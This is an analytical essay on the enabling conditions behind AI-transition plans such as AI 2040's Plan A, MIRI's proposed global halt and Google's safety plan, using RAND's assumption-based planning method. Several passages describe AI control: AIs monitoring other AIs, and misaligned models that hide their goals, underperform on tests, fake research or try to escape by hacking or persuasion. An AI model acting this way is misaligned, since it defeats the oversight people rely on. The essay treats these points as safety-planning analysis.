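# Unstated Assumptions in Plans for the Transition to Advanced AI

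## The plans and what they take for granted

A plan for the AI transition is a published account of how to avoid catastrophe while moving from today's AI to systems far more capable than any human. Some authors want governments to halt AI development, some want one country to build such systems first and use its advantage well, and others expect rivals to hold each other back. Even if all its steps are carried out, each plan can succeed only if certain facts about the world are favourable, and its authors don't control those facts.

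The AI Futures Project, a small US nonprofit, released *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which Washington and Beijing agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every mental task) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. They call the story a recommendation, not a prediction. Their estimates of the chance that it happens range from 3 to 15 percent, according to Hamamoto's reader's guide to the scenario, *What Is AI 2040?* (2026).

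The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages of Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that in the story, by design, America "makes only good choices". Everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when they stand to gain from it. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't stipulate the political change the policy depends on.

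That objection is partly unfair, because any recommendation to the US government has to assume that the government might accept it. But Plan A also assumes that American governments will keep choosing well through the elections of 2032 and 2036, since the president proposes the deal in 2029 and the story runs to 2040. Alexander concedes that readers may be sceptical about this later period. The authors answer that trustworthy AI forecasters will by then be advising voters, politicians and the press.

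### Conditions, and three ways of treating them

The research group Convergence Analysis says a complete plan should describe a desired end and how to reach it, and calls this a "theory of victory," a military term. The end must be a state where the risk of an AI catastrophe is negligible and stays negligible for a very long time, and where humanity isn't locked into a future it would regret. The account of how to reach it must be plausible and specify actions for somebody to take. "We get lucky and AI hits a technical wall" doesn't qualify because it specifies no actions.

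An enabling condition is something that must be true for a plan to work but that the plan's own steps do not bring about. For example, one step of Plan A is to send inspectors into data centres, and China's willingness to let them in is an enabling condition because the Chinese government makes that decision.

Enabling conditions like these are easy to confuse with the premises that motivate a plan. Barnett and Scher, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that favours a global halt, start from the premise that humans are likely to lose control of AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says openly that it does not argue for this premise thoroughly, and refers readers to earlier work. If the premise is false, the halt is unnecessary, whereas a false enabling condition would make the halt impossible or cause it to collapse.

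Authors can argue for an enabling condition, state it without defending it, or not mention it. Plan A has an example of each.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists other people's main criticisms of the plan, and the first two are that America would never do it and that China would never do it. Plan A makes a detailed case that China would agree. It argues that China shares American worries about speed, social disruption and possible extinction, and that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is behind in the race. Plan A states America's original decision to seek the deal without arguing for it, and Alexander calls that decision narrative fiat.

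Plan A also depends on the unstated assumption that the world will get through the years of delay without a catastrophe that advanced AI might have helped to prevent, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Alexander raises this trade-off himself and notes that it does not appear in the main text. He thinks it still allows for decades of delay.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A assumes that the US government will believe in superintelligence and still leave the AI companies private. A reader commenting under the project's announcement argues that a government that believed in superintelligence would not leave it in private hands, and that one that didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China. His objection holds, though he was wrong to complain that the project never considers the government taking over the companies. In Plan B, one of the alternatives it sketches, the major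 labs' staff, chips and algorithms go into a single project under the president, as Hamamoto describes it.

The grades record only how authors treated a condition, and a condition they argued for at length can still be false.

### The vocabulary

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system's goals to match what people intend. Barnett and Scher describe it as developers understanding their systems well enough to shape the systems' goals, which they think may take decades. Control is a fallback for AI that might not be aligned. Developers keep the AI in guarded data centres, watch everything it does, and still get useful work out of it. Alexander says Plan A relies mainly on control while AI stays near the level of the best human experts, and that control would not work on a superintelligence.

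Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. Most of the worry is about AI that automates AI research, because each generation could help build the next one faster. A takeoff might last months or many years, and a short one could end before a ten-year plan is complete.

Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that build the most capable systems. The lead margin is how far ahead of its nearest rival the front-runner is, measured in time, so it is also the longest the front-runner can delay without being overtaken. A developer nine months ahead, for example, can spend up to nine months on safety.

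A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act. MIRI writes in its *Summary* (2026), a plain-language restatement of Barnett and Scher's work, that a disaster governments recognise as a sign of worse to come might lead to a short pause, which would give them time to prepare a longer one. MIRI adds that nobody can guarantee such a warning before the catastrophe.

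Verification means checking that a party keeps an agreement without having to trust its word. It has to catch covert projects, in which one party hides AI development from the others. Alexander describes the goal as a deal worth signing even if you expect the other side to cheat as hard as it can.

Handoff is the point at which humans let AI systems take over safety research or important decisions. In Plan A, a large handoff comes around 2040, when governments give aligned AIs the final say over decisions such as nuclear launch while people continue to run day-to-day policy. It then matters who the controller is, meaning the person, company, government or other body whose instructions the most powerful aligned AI follows. Alignment by itself only makes an AI do what its controller intends, and the controller may intend harm.

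### How earlier surveys sorted the plans

Convergence Analysis sorted plans by the end they aim at, and arrived at three theories of victory.

The first is a moratorium, in which countries jointly keep AI below some threshold for as long as necessary. It requires unprecedented global coordination and tight control over who can use large amounts of computing power. The second is an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that polices everybody else. A first mover could impose it, or several powers could set it up together. It requires that somebody has solved the problem of controlling such a system and that the builders get the design right, since they may have no chance to correct a mistake afterwards. The third is defensive acceleration, Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin's idea of developing protective technologies faster than destructive ones.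 It requires that defence can stay ahead, that people can tell in advance which technologies are defensive, and that private companies have some reason to build them.

Two of the three plans have precedents in the 1940s. Niels Bohr tried to interest Roosevelt and Churchill in coordinating with the Soviet Union before a nuclear arms race began, and Bertrand Russell proposed that America use its brief monopoly on the bomb to force disarmament on everyone else.

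The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, offers a finer sorting. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, distinguishes nine visions by how much government is involved, how centralized AI development is, and how states relate to one another. The researchers rate each vision for feasibility and for its effect on three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power.

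Delaney and colleagues use "cruxes" to mean uncertain facts, such as the pace of AI progress or how far AI will change the balance between states, on which both the feasibility and the desirability of a vision depend. Cruxes are close to enabling conditions, but an enabling condition concerns only feasibility. The difference matters because a fact can make a plan both workable and unattractive. A large American lead over China makes a go-it-alone strategy more feasible, but Delaney and colleagues point out that enlarging the lead looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. Better cybersecurity at AI developers, by contrast, is desirable in almost all nine visions.

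Barnett and Scher sort by what governments do, and they are the most explicit of the three about conditions.

Their favoured scenario is Off Switch and Halt, in which countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use them. The scenario needs political will, and the two authors say there is not yet enough of it. According to MIRI, the halt must also be lasting, global and enforceable. Controlling the supply of advanced chips looks like a promising way to enforce it now because so few firms make them, but will be much less promising if the supply chain expands before governments act.

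In the US National Project, the US government races to build superintelligence and uses it to stop everyone else from building it. Barnett and Scher list many conditions for this plan. The United States must hold a substantial lead and keep the technology from spreading. Rivals must not resort to sabotage or war. The project must keep an explosive takeoff under control and then use its superior technology to establish a stable international order. MIRI adds that the project needs an accurate way to measure its lead, which is hard when a model may deliberately underperform on tests.

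Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies make the key decisions. It lasts only if governments stay in the background even as AI becomes militarily decisive, and Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how that would happen.

Threat of Sabotage is the scenario in which states keep each other's AI weak by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far. It works only if security at the main AI projects is strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology but weak enough for rival states to spy on the projects and damage them. Rivals must also be able to detect and stop a project before it gains a decisive advantage.

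Barnett and Scher also rated how much of each main risk the scenarios carry:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are the two authors' own judgements, based mainly on the general description of each scenario. The "low" ratings for Off Switch and Halt therefore reflect how safe the world would be with a working halt. They are not adjusted for the chance that nobody manages to build one, because difficulty of implementation is listed separately as a drawback. A reader who ranks the plans by the ratings alone is assuming that the conditions each plan depends on will be met.

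A second reason for care is that Barnett and Scher reject three of their four scenarios as reckless, so the conditions they attach to those three come from critics. They acknowledge that earlier descriptions were often vague and that they may have misrepresented other people's positions. Finding out whether proponents of a national project or of mutual sabotage argue for these conditions requires reading the proponents' own texts.

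### Three families and eight conditions

For the purpose of comparing conditions, three families are enough.

The first family of plans relies on international agreement. It includes Plan A, Off Switch and Halt, and the moratorium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft of such an agreement, which would halt dangerous advances and leave today's safe applications in use.

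The second family relies on one careful leader, a company or country that gets ahead and uses its advantage to make AI safer. The US National Project is the governmental version, and it might turn into an AI Leviathan if a first mover succeeded. The third family relies on deterrence or resilience. Either rivals restrain each other with threats, or societies become resilient enough to limit the damage from dangerous AI. Threat of Sabotage and defensive acceleration belong to this family.

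Real proposals combine the families. In Plan B of *AI 2040*, for instance, America sabotages Chinese projects to lengthen its own lead. Light-Touch is more a description of the present than a plan, though its defenders tend to rely on resilience.

Eight enabling conditions recur across the families:

1. AI progress, and takeoff above all, is slow enough for people to carry out the plan's steps in time.
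2. Clear warnings come before a catastrophe, and somebody with power acts on them.
3. The front-runner has a usable lead margin and knows roughly how long it is.
4. Frontier developers accept limits that cost them money, speed or position.
5. Verification works well enough to catch a covert project before it matters.
6. Governments can understand, decide and enforce at the necessary pace, and can keep it up.
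7. The United States and China avoid war, including over Taiwan, and any deal between them outlasts their other quarrels.
8. Whoever controls aligned AI at the end uses it well.

No plan needs all eight conditions equally, and the conditions are not independent. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A's data centres is one to two years from ready, so in that plan the fifth condition presupposes some of the first. The third often depends on the second, because a developer with months to spare may see no reason to use them until something goes visibly wrong.

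## How to find the assumptions a plan does not state

Authors or critics had already named most of the eight conditions. Conditions that nobody has named are harder to find. Military planners worked on ways to find such conditions long before anyone wrote a plan for advanced AI.

### RAND's five steps

RAND, a nonprofit US research institution, developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The Army had been planning by extrapolating trends to a most likely future, which becomes risky when the world is unstable. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) instead start from an existing plan and ask what its planners took for granted. Their main example is Army 21, an exercise that planned Army doctrine up to 30 years ahead.

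The first step is to list the important assumptions. An assumption is any claim about the future that underlies what an organisation does or plans to do. It is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly if the claim were false. James Dewar later renamed important assumptions "load-bearing" assumptions. By this definition, even an assumption about a major part of an organisation's work can be unimportant. The Army had spent a lot of money preparing to fight alongside other countries' forces, but its plans would have stayed the same if it fought alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would keep working was important, because the new doctrine depended heavily on them.

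Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the doctrine, 15 stated and eight implicit. The 1993 report gives nine of the 23 as examples, and the researchers judged in retrospect that only the implicit ones among the nine were arguably important. The sample is small and was chosen by the people who invented the method, but it suggests that a plan's own list of assumptions is a poor guide to where the plan is weak. Nobody had noticed some of the implicit assumptions, and people preferred not to discuss others, such as the assumption that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years.

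The second step is to find the vulnerable assumptions, which are those that a plausible event could make false within the period the plan covers. To stop people from extrapolating the news, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 RAND analysts and Army officers to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army's purpose had become. Their questions revealed what they thought might change. One person asked whether the United States was still the world's policeman, which cast doubt on the assumption that the Army would keep a leading role in global stability.

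In step three, the planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate an assumption is weakening or strengthening. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. For example, rivals demonstrating countermeasures to American long-range weapons would be a clear signpost. For the Army's global role, a workshop found no single event that would be conclusive. Even United Nations intervention in three of the next four conflicts would only be suggestive.

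The last two steps produce actions. A shaping action, such as paying for research to defeat the countermeasures, helps keep an assumption true. A hedging action prepares for the assumption's failure, and planners find one by planning again as though the assumption had already failed. Participants in the workshop imagined a world in which the United Nations kept the peace with regional armies and the US Army had little to do abroad. They redesigned the Army around a small combat force, a large reserve for work at home, and active-duty soldiers to train the reserve. They preferred this world to their own, so they also listed shaping actions to help bring it about.

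Preparing for an assumption to fail (hedging) can undermine efforts to keep it true (shaping). Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where backing away to get a head start may provoke the attack that standing your ground was meant to prevent. Governments that sign an AI agreement would face the same problem, because openly preparing for its collapse gives the other side a reason to leave.

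With *M* assumptions that might fail, there are 2^*M* − 1 combinations of failures, which is 255 for eight assumptions. To keep the work manageable, Dewar and colleagues advise planners to study each failure alone unless a particular combination clearly needs attention. This is a weakness of the method for AI plans, because several of their assumptions may well fail together.

Evidence that the method works comes mostly from its developers. The 1993 report acknowledges that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method, and proposes judging the method by whether planners find it useful. Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, says a typical application turns up one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, for example, Dewar pointed out to a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans assumed the economic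 boom would continue. The planner agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

### Where to look in a text

If a plan doesn't say why it recommends something, Dewar and colleagues suggest looking at each statement about what the organisation "will" do and asking what the world would have to be like for that to be the right choice. The most useful statements reflect a real choice, such as "We will stress offensive operations", which implies something about future wars because an army could sensibly do the opposite. Readers can infer almost nothing from "We will produce the highest quality soldiers", because every army wants good soldiers.

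*Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar* (2026), a blog summary of Dewar's book, adds "must" to the words to search for. The blogger thinks "will" reveals planners' beliefs about the world, while "must" reveals their beliefs about their own capabilities and constraints. Laws contain many "must" statements. Under California's SB-1047, a 2024 bill on the most capable AI models, developers must be able to completely shut down any covered model under their control. This requirement makes sense only if developers have a working shutdown mechanism.

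The blogger also recommends using "therefore" to connect an action to the belief behind it. For example, a company presumably believes demand will rise, and therefore builds a factory. An expensive action with no stated belief behind it is a warning sign, because either the action is pointless or the planners have not noticed what they believe.

Showing that a plan depends on an unstated condition takes more than noting that the plan doesn't mention it. Dewar and colleagues would have a critic point to the places where the plan relies on the condition, explain how the plan would suffer without it, and note that the planners don't discuss what to do if it fails. They also recommend reading speeches and earlier studies and talking to the planners. For AI plans, this means checking the supplements and the authors' replies to critics before accusing anyone of an oversight.

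Dewar suggests also showing the planners' list to outsiders, with a note saying that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. People enjoy pointing out something obvious that others forgot, and he says some of the most critical implicit assumptions turn up this way.

None of this works well on a plan that avoids hard choices. RAND once tried the method on an Army equipment wish list that ignored cost, and learned little because the list covered almost anything that might happen. The list reflected a particular view of the future only after the Army had cut it to fit a budget. Many AI plans are closer to the original list, since they recommend better security, more safety research and stronger institutions without specifying which to give up first.

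### The key assumptions check

American intelligence analysts learn a shorter exercise called the key assumptions check. *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a US government manual, describes it in four steps. Analysts first write down their current conclusion, then list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to hold. They challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions. Finally, they cut the list to the premises the conclusion can't do without and ask what information would make them abandon those.

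The manual illustrates this with the sniper attacks around Washington in 2002. Investigators were looking for a lone white man in a white van, but the killers were a man and a teenager, both black, in a blue car. If the investigators had written down their assumptions, they might have seen how little evidence supported some of them.

There is little evidence that such exercises improve judgement. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, tested a related technique called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts score each piece of evidence against every rival explanation. Analysts who had just learned the technique and used it were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no set method. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by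 61 percent.

That study didn't test the key assumptions check, and estimating probabilities is a different task from noticing what is missing from a plan. A technique could easily be good for finding what is missing and useless for estimating probabilities. It seems safest to use these methods to list things to investigate, and not to trust a forecast more because someone used them.

### Writing the plan out as a story

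The AI Futures Project's method is to write down, step by step, a plausible future in which a proposal makes things better. The project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) lists six weaknesses that this can expose.

The simplest weakness is the "applause light", a proposal that mainly appeals to values nobody objects to. A call for democratic, multinational AI development, for example, may have no details behind it. A second weakness is a bad analogy, such as expecting retraining to help workers displaced by AI because it helped displaced workers in the past. It helped then because there were jobs for them to move to, but AI that could do all knowledge work might soon do the new jobs as well.

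Other unstated assumptions are consequences that nobody has worked out. The project quotes the writer Gwern, who asks people who want to beat China to advanced AI what they would do next. Suppose America gets there a year ahead and China responds with a crash programme. America could sabotage the programme, sell China the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth, and the goal of "winning the race" is compatible with all three.

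Plans can also rest on optimistic assumptions, especially that some actor will ignore its own incentives. The project's test for these is the question "Is the world in equilibrium?", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what everyone else is doing. If two countries were racing before they signed an agreement, each probably still wants to break out of it, so the story needs a reason why neither does.

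A reader commenting on the post objects that this test fails for leaders who act on ego or whim, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. The project partly anticipated this objection by allowing actors to be ignorant, fail to coordinate or overlook options, provided the author states the reason. By that standard, America's good behaviour in Plan A is at least a declared exception, because Alexander says it is there by design.

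Inconsistency is the fifth weakness, and the project found one in its own draft. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform human programmers. They then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to build it. This is the best evidence for the method, because the team knew the subject well and still missed the problem until they had to put events in order.

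Finally, a proposal may fail to address the most important problem. The project imagines an American company in 2027 with an AI that speeds up its research fifty-fold and may be misaligned, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can press on and risk losing control of the AI, or stop and lose its lead. A law making AI developers liable for harm doesn't help much with that decision. The project accepts that such a law might matter a great deal if the main danger were criminals misusing AI. It criticizes people who propose liability even though the dangers they fear are a race and misalignment.

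The project acknowledges four drawbacks of using stories. Readers may argue over details that don't matter, because a story doesn't show which parts are essential or which the author is confident about. Busy officials can absorb a list of principles faster than a story. Writers may become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. They may also become too attached to one future, since people judge events more likely when they can easily imagine them. The project's remedy for this last problem is to write several scenarios and favour policies that would work in many of them.

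### Three questions for several proposals at once

A government that has not yet chosen among proposals can look for the assumptions they share. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, did this for five American proposals from 2023 and 2024. The proposals came from OpenAI, a group of civil society organisations, 24 scholars, the California legislature (SB-1047) and four US senators.

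Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, first broke each proposal into why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They then asked three questions about how the parts fit together:

1. Which risks are important to mitigate, and who should have primary oversight of the most advanced AI?
2. Who is given tasks, and can they carry them out?
3. Would the proposed tools achieve the proposal's objectives?

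The second question was the most revealing. Four of the five proposals depend on the government having enough technical talent, four on outside auditors who can inspect advanced AI systems, and four on developers who can turn general guidance into practice. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that all of this exists yet, citing a shortage of technical talent in the United States, auditors who lack independence, and poorly designed audit standards.

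OpenAI's proposal shows how quickly such an assumption can fail. In October 2023 the company gave its Superalignment team the job of aligning superintelligent AI, but by May 2024 the team no longer existed.

All five proposals require risk management standards and some sharing of information between developers, users and government. They agree much less about which techniques reduce harm, such as watermarking AI output or monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power. CSET concludes that policymakers can make progress without choosing one proposal, by investing in what several of them need. That is good advice when the shared need is something money can buy, like auditors, but it helps less when the need is political will.

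The researchers left out the question of when to govern, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of events. This is a large omission for plans that have to work during a takeoff. A government might become able to audit AI companies three years too late, and asking the three questions would not reveal the delay.

### Eight conditions at once

Finding the assumptions is only useful if one then asks how likely they are to hold together. Michael Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, applies this to the safety plan that Google published in April 2025, which he considered the best from any leading AI company. He says it needs at least eight things to be true:

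1. AI capabilities improve fairly predictably, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. After stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Google or somebody else can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests can bring out dangerous capabilities where they exist.
5. The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it doesn't need to be aligned.
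6. Google will devote enough computing power to alignment when it could do something more profitable.
7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not already an existential threat.
8. Strong AI that falls short of superintelligence can solve alignment at all.

Dickens gives Google credit for stating the first condition openly. He also says he wrote most of the article soon after the plan appeared and isn't sure how companies' plans have changed since.

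He argues that the plan fails if any of the eight conditions is false. If the conditions are independent and each has a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 17 percent. For the plan to have a 90 percent chance overall, each condition would need a nearly 99 percent chance of holding.

This kind of calculation can give too low an estimate when it lists many steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump roughly even odds at each of six hurdles and therefore about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. But a candidate who has cleared five hurdles is stronger than he looked at the start, so his odds at the sixth should be better than even. People also hesitate to say that anything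 is 99 percent likely, so dividing the same plan into more steps tends to lower the estimate.

If eight conditions each have a 90 percent chance of holding and nothing is known about how they are related, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 20 to 90 percent. It is 90 percent if they all hold or fail together, and 20 percent if no more than one can fail. The 43 percent figure is right only if the conditions are independent, and some of Dickens's are clearly related. A company that understands AI well enough to know which capabilities are dangerous is probably also better at testing for them. The fix is to estimate the chance of each condition given that the earlier ones have held.

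Dickens may also overstate how badly one failure would undermine the plan. He quotes Google's claim to have two lines of defence, one in the model's training and one in the system around it. If tests miss a dangerous capability, the second might still limit the damage.

His remedy holds up against both objections. He wants "breadth-first" plans with several actions, where one works even if the condition another depends on is false. If three independent routes each have a 40 percent chance of success, the chance that all three fail is 0.6^3, or about 22 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78 percent.

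Suppose, though, that all three routes need one shared condition with a 50 percent chance, and that each then works 80 percent of the time. Each route still has a 40 percent chance on its own, so checking them one at a time would show no difference. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.2^3), or about 50 percent, and adding more routes that need the same condition can't raise it above 50 percent. One possible shared condition, from a reader's reply to Dickens, is that a single 16-hour training run can't produce a wildly superhuman AI without warning. If it could, the reader thinks no plan would help, though he also thinks the evidence on how AI improves with scale is against this possibility.

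Counting conditions is a poor way to compare plans, because one condition with a 10 percent chance is less likely to be met than eight independent conditions, each with a 90 percent chance, are to all be met. Dickens favours paths that depend on few conditions, and reads Barnett and Scher's report as implying that a global halt depends on the fewest. He concedes in a footnote that what matters is the probability that all the conditions are met.

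### One sentence through all five steps

Google says of its second line of defence, "we consider how to mitigate harm even if the model is misaligned". RAND's method shows how much depends on this wording.

A reader can find an unstated assumption by joining a plan's reason to its action with "therefore" and asking what must be true for the action to make sense. For example, the model might be misaligned, therefore Google puts safeguards around it. This makes sense only if the safeguards can contain a model that is trying to get past them. The plan depends on this assumption, because without it Google has one line of defence instead of two. A less obvious assumption is that the two lines don't fail for the same reason. If a company uses one AI to watch another and both had the same flawed training, the same flaw could defeat both lines.

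The next step is to ask what could make the main assumption false. A new model might be so much more capable than the last one that safeguards designed for the last one no longer work. Google assumes that progress will be continuous enough to avoid this. In a discussion of *On Google's Safety Plan*, a reader doubted that a safety case could take continuity for granted. Someone defending the plan replied that it should handle bigger jumps than those between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but acknowledged that continuous progress can still be very fast and that they could be wrong about jumps.

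A signpost would be a test in which a model tries to do something forbidden and gets past the monitors, which would clearly show that the monitoring is inadequate. If no model got past them, that would be weaker evidence of safety, because a misaligned model might hold back during tests, and Dewar and colleagues warn against signposts that an opponent can fake.

As a shaping action, Google could limit how much more capable each new model is than the last model whose safeguards it has tested. To find a hedging action, Google would have to imagine that the monitors had already failed. Someone would then need the authority to shut the model down at once, and essential work would have to continue without it. Google could choose that person now and keep an older, weaker model ready to take over the work.

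## Plans that slow AI by international agreement

Plan A and MIRI's draft agreement both begin with a deal between the United States and China that lets each country check how the other uses its AI chips. Under Plan A, AI keeps improving at a supervised pace for several years. The MIRI draft instead stops the most advanced work until somebody can show that it is safe to continue, which may take decades.

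### Plan A from crisis to handoff

The story in *Introducing Plan A* begins in the late 2020s, when AI companies are close to an intelligence explosion, a takeoff too fast for people to keep up with. It describes several "Mythos moments", named after Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that prompted a response from the US government in 2026. These moments convince US officials that they are losing control, but the officials fear that if they slow down only American companies, China will overtake them. In 2029 a new president proposes that both countries slow down together.

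Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave the plan's four principles in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published:

1. Buy time. AI research makes progress every year, without an intelligence explosion.
2. Make research totally transparent. Developers publish how they train their models and what they do in their research clusters, while customers' conversations stay private.
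3. Spread AI broadly. No company or government has AI far beyond what everyone else can use.
4. Keep the progress reversible. If the deal collapses, the data centres built under it get destroyed.

Kokotajlo expects slower progress and open research to spread AI without much further effort, because competitors can learn from the leaders and have time to catch up. Reversibility matters because computing power keeps growing during the deal. If everyone went back to racing, they might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before, and the race would be faster.

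Under the deal, both countries account for nearly all their AI chips and move them into data centres that the other can inspect. Each government still regulates its own companies. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to one of the plan's critics, says the deal creates no central planner for the world's AI.

Kokotajlo imagines the two governments continuing to work together closely after signing a treaty. His model is the American alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when the two governments' staffs were in constant contact even though the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project.

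From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train better AI under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and at the same rate. Everyone in the world can use the results. Other countries accept the rules in return for access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

The scenario has a lot of wealth to share, with the economy growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs. A "citizen's dividend" supports the rest, starting at $25,000 per person in 2033. Governments limit growth to one doubling a year. Alexander explains that they might want limits because, if America grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, and America could crush its rival.

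In the mid-2030s both countries stop raising the ceiling, with AI at roughly the level of the best human experts. These systems may not be aligned, so the plan relies on control. Network connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search people for USB drives. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything a model does and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Researchers also build deliberately misaligned models under tight security, to learn whether such an AI could escape by hacking or by persuading people.

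Protected by these defences, AIs do alignment research. People start with AIs they don't fully trust and use whatever good work they can get from them to build AIs that won't fake their research. Those AIs then do tens of billions of researcher-years of work. In Alexander's best case, they replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind whose alignment they can prove.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why this will take more than a few months. A misaligned AI that understands its situation may hide its goals until it no longer needs to, so testing won't reliably expose the worst mistakes. Developers may have to stop and redo their work several times on the way to superintelligence. Safety measures may also add time. He thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't finish in a decade, but he finds a few years plausible with a billion aligned AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed.

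In Plan A, the handoff comes around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says the quick timing is only for narrative flow. He would give the AIs until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure it was safe. The plan also allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors think there is a 5 to 20 percent chance that Plan A or something like it happens, slightly higher than the 3 to 15 percent in Hamamoto's guide. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happens, there is roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Together, his estimate and the authors' imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world takes this route and avoids catastrophe. He compares the plan to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", and the odds are similar, since one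 chamber in six is about 17 percent. He recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### A halt that may last decades

Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's technical governance team, published their draft agreement in November 2025. Their case for a halt starts with training, an automated process that sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more. Nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give a system a particular goal, and developers have not managed to stop today's models from lying to users or cheating on tasks. Aligning a superintelligence is much harder, and people may not be able to recover from a mistake. The team adds that accepting even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be wholly out of line with how governments treat other risks, such as those of nuclear power.

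They also argue that the halt must cover every country. If the United States paused alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two powers would therefore form an Executive Council and bring in the rest of the world by rewarding countries with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and penalizing them with sanctions.

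The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model. It suggests two thresholds:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval, and inspectors check that they use only permitted methods.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.

Nobody may keep more than about 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly half its maximum at a common level of precision, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. The limit therefore seriously hinders the largest illegal training runs, but not those just above the lower threshold.

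Limits on computing power would stop working if researchers discovered how to make dangerous AI with much less of it. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors could interview them, and whistleblowers could report violations. The ban would not cover narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

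If a country were caught working towards superintelligence, the others would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

The restrictions would stay until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. The team leaves the exact conditions open, but possible tests include a record of several years in which researchers solve alignment problems, and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Since they don't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement right away, an appendix describes how to build up to it in stages. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but would become less effective as AI advances.

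The team concedes that, under a halt, the world would go without some beneficial AI, America would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspections could expose sensitive information. The agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though the team thinks the present course creates more.

### Why one plan keeps going and the other stops

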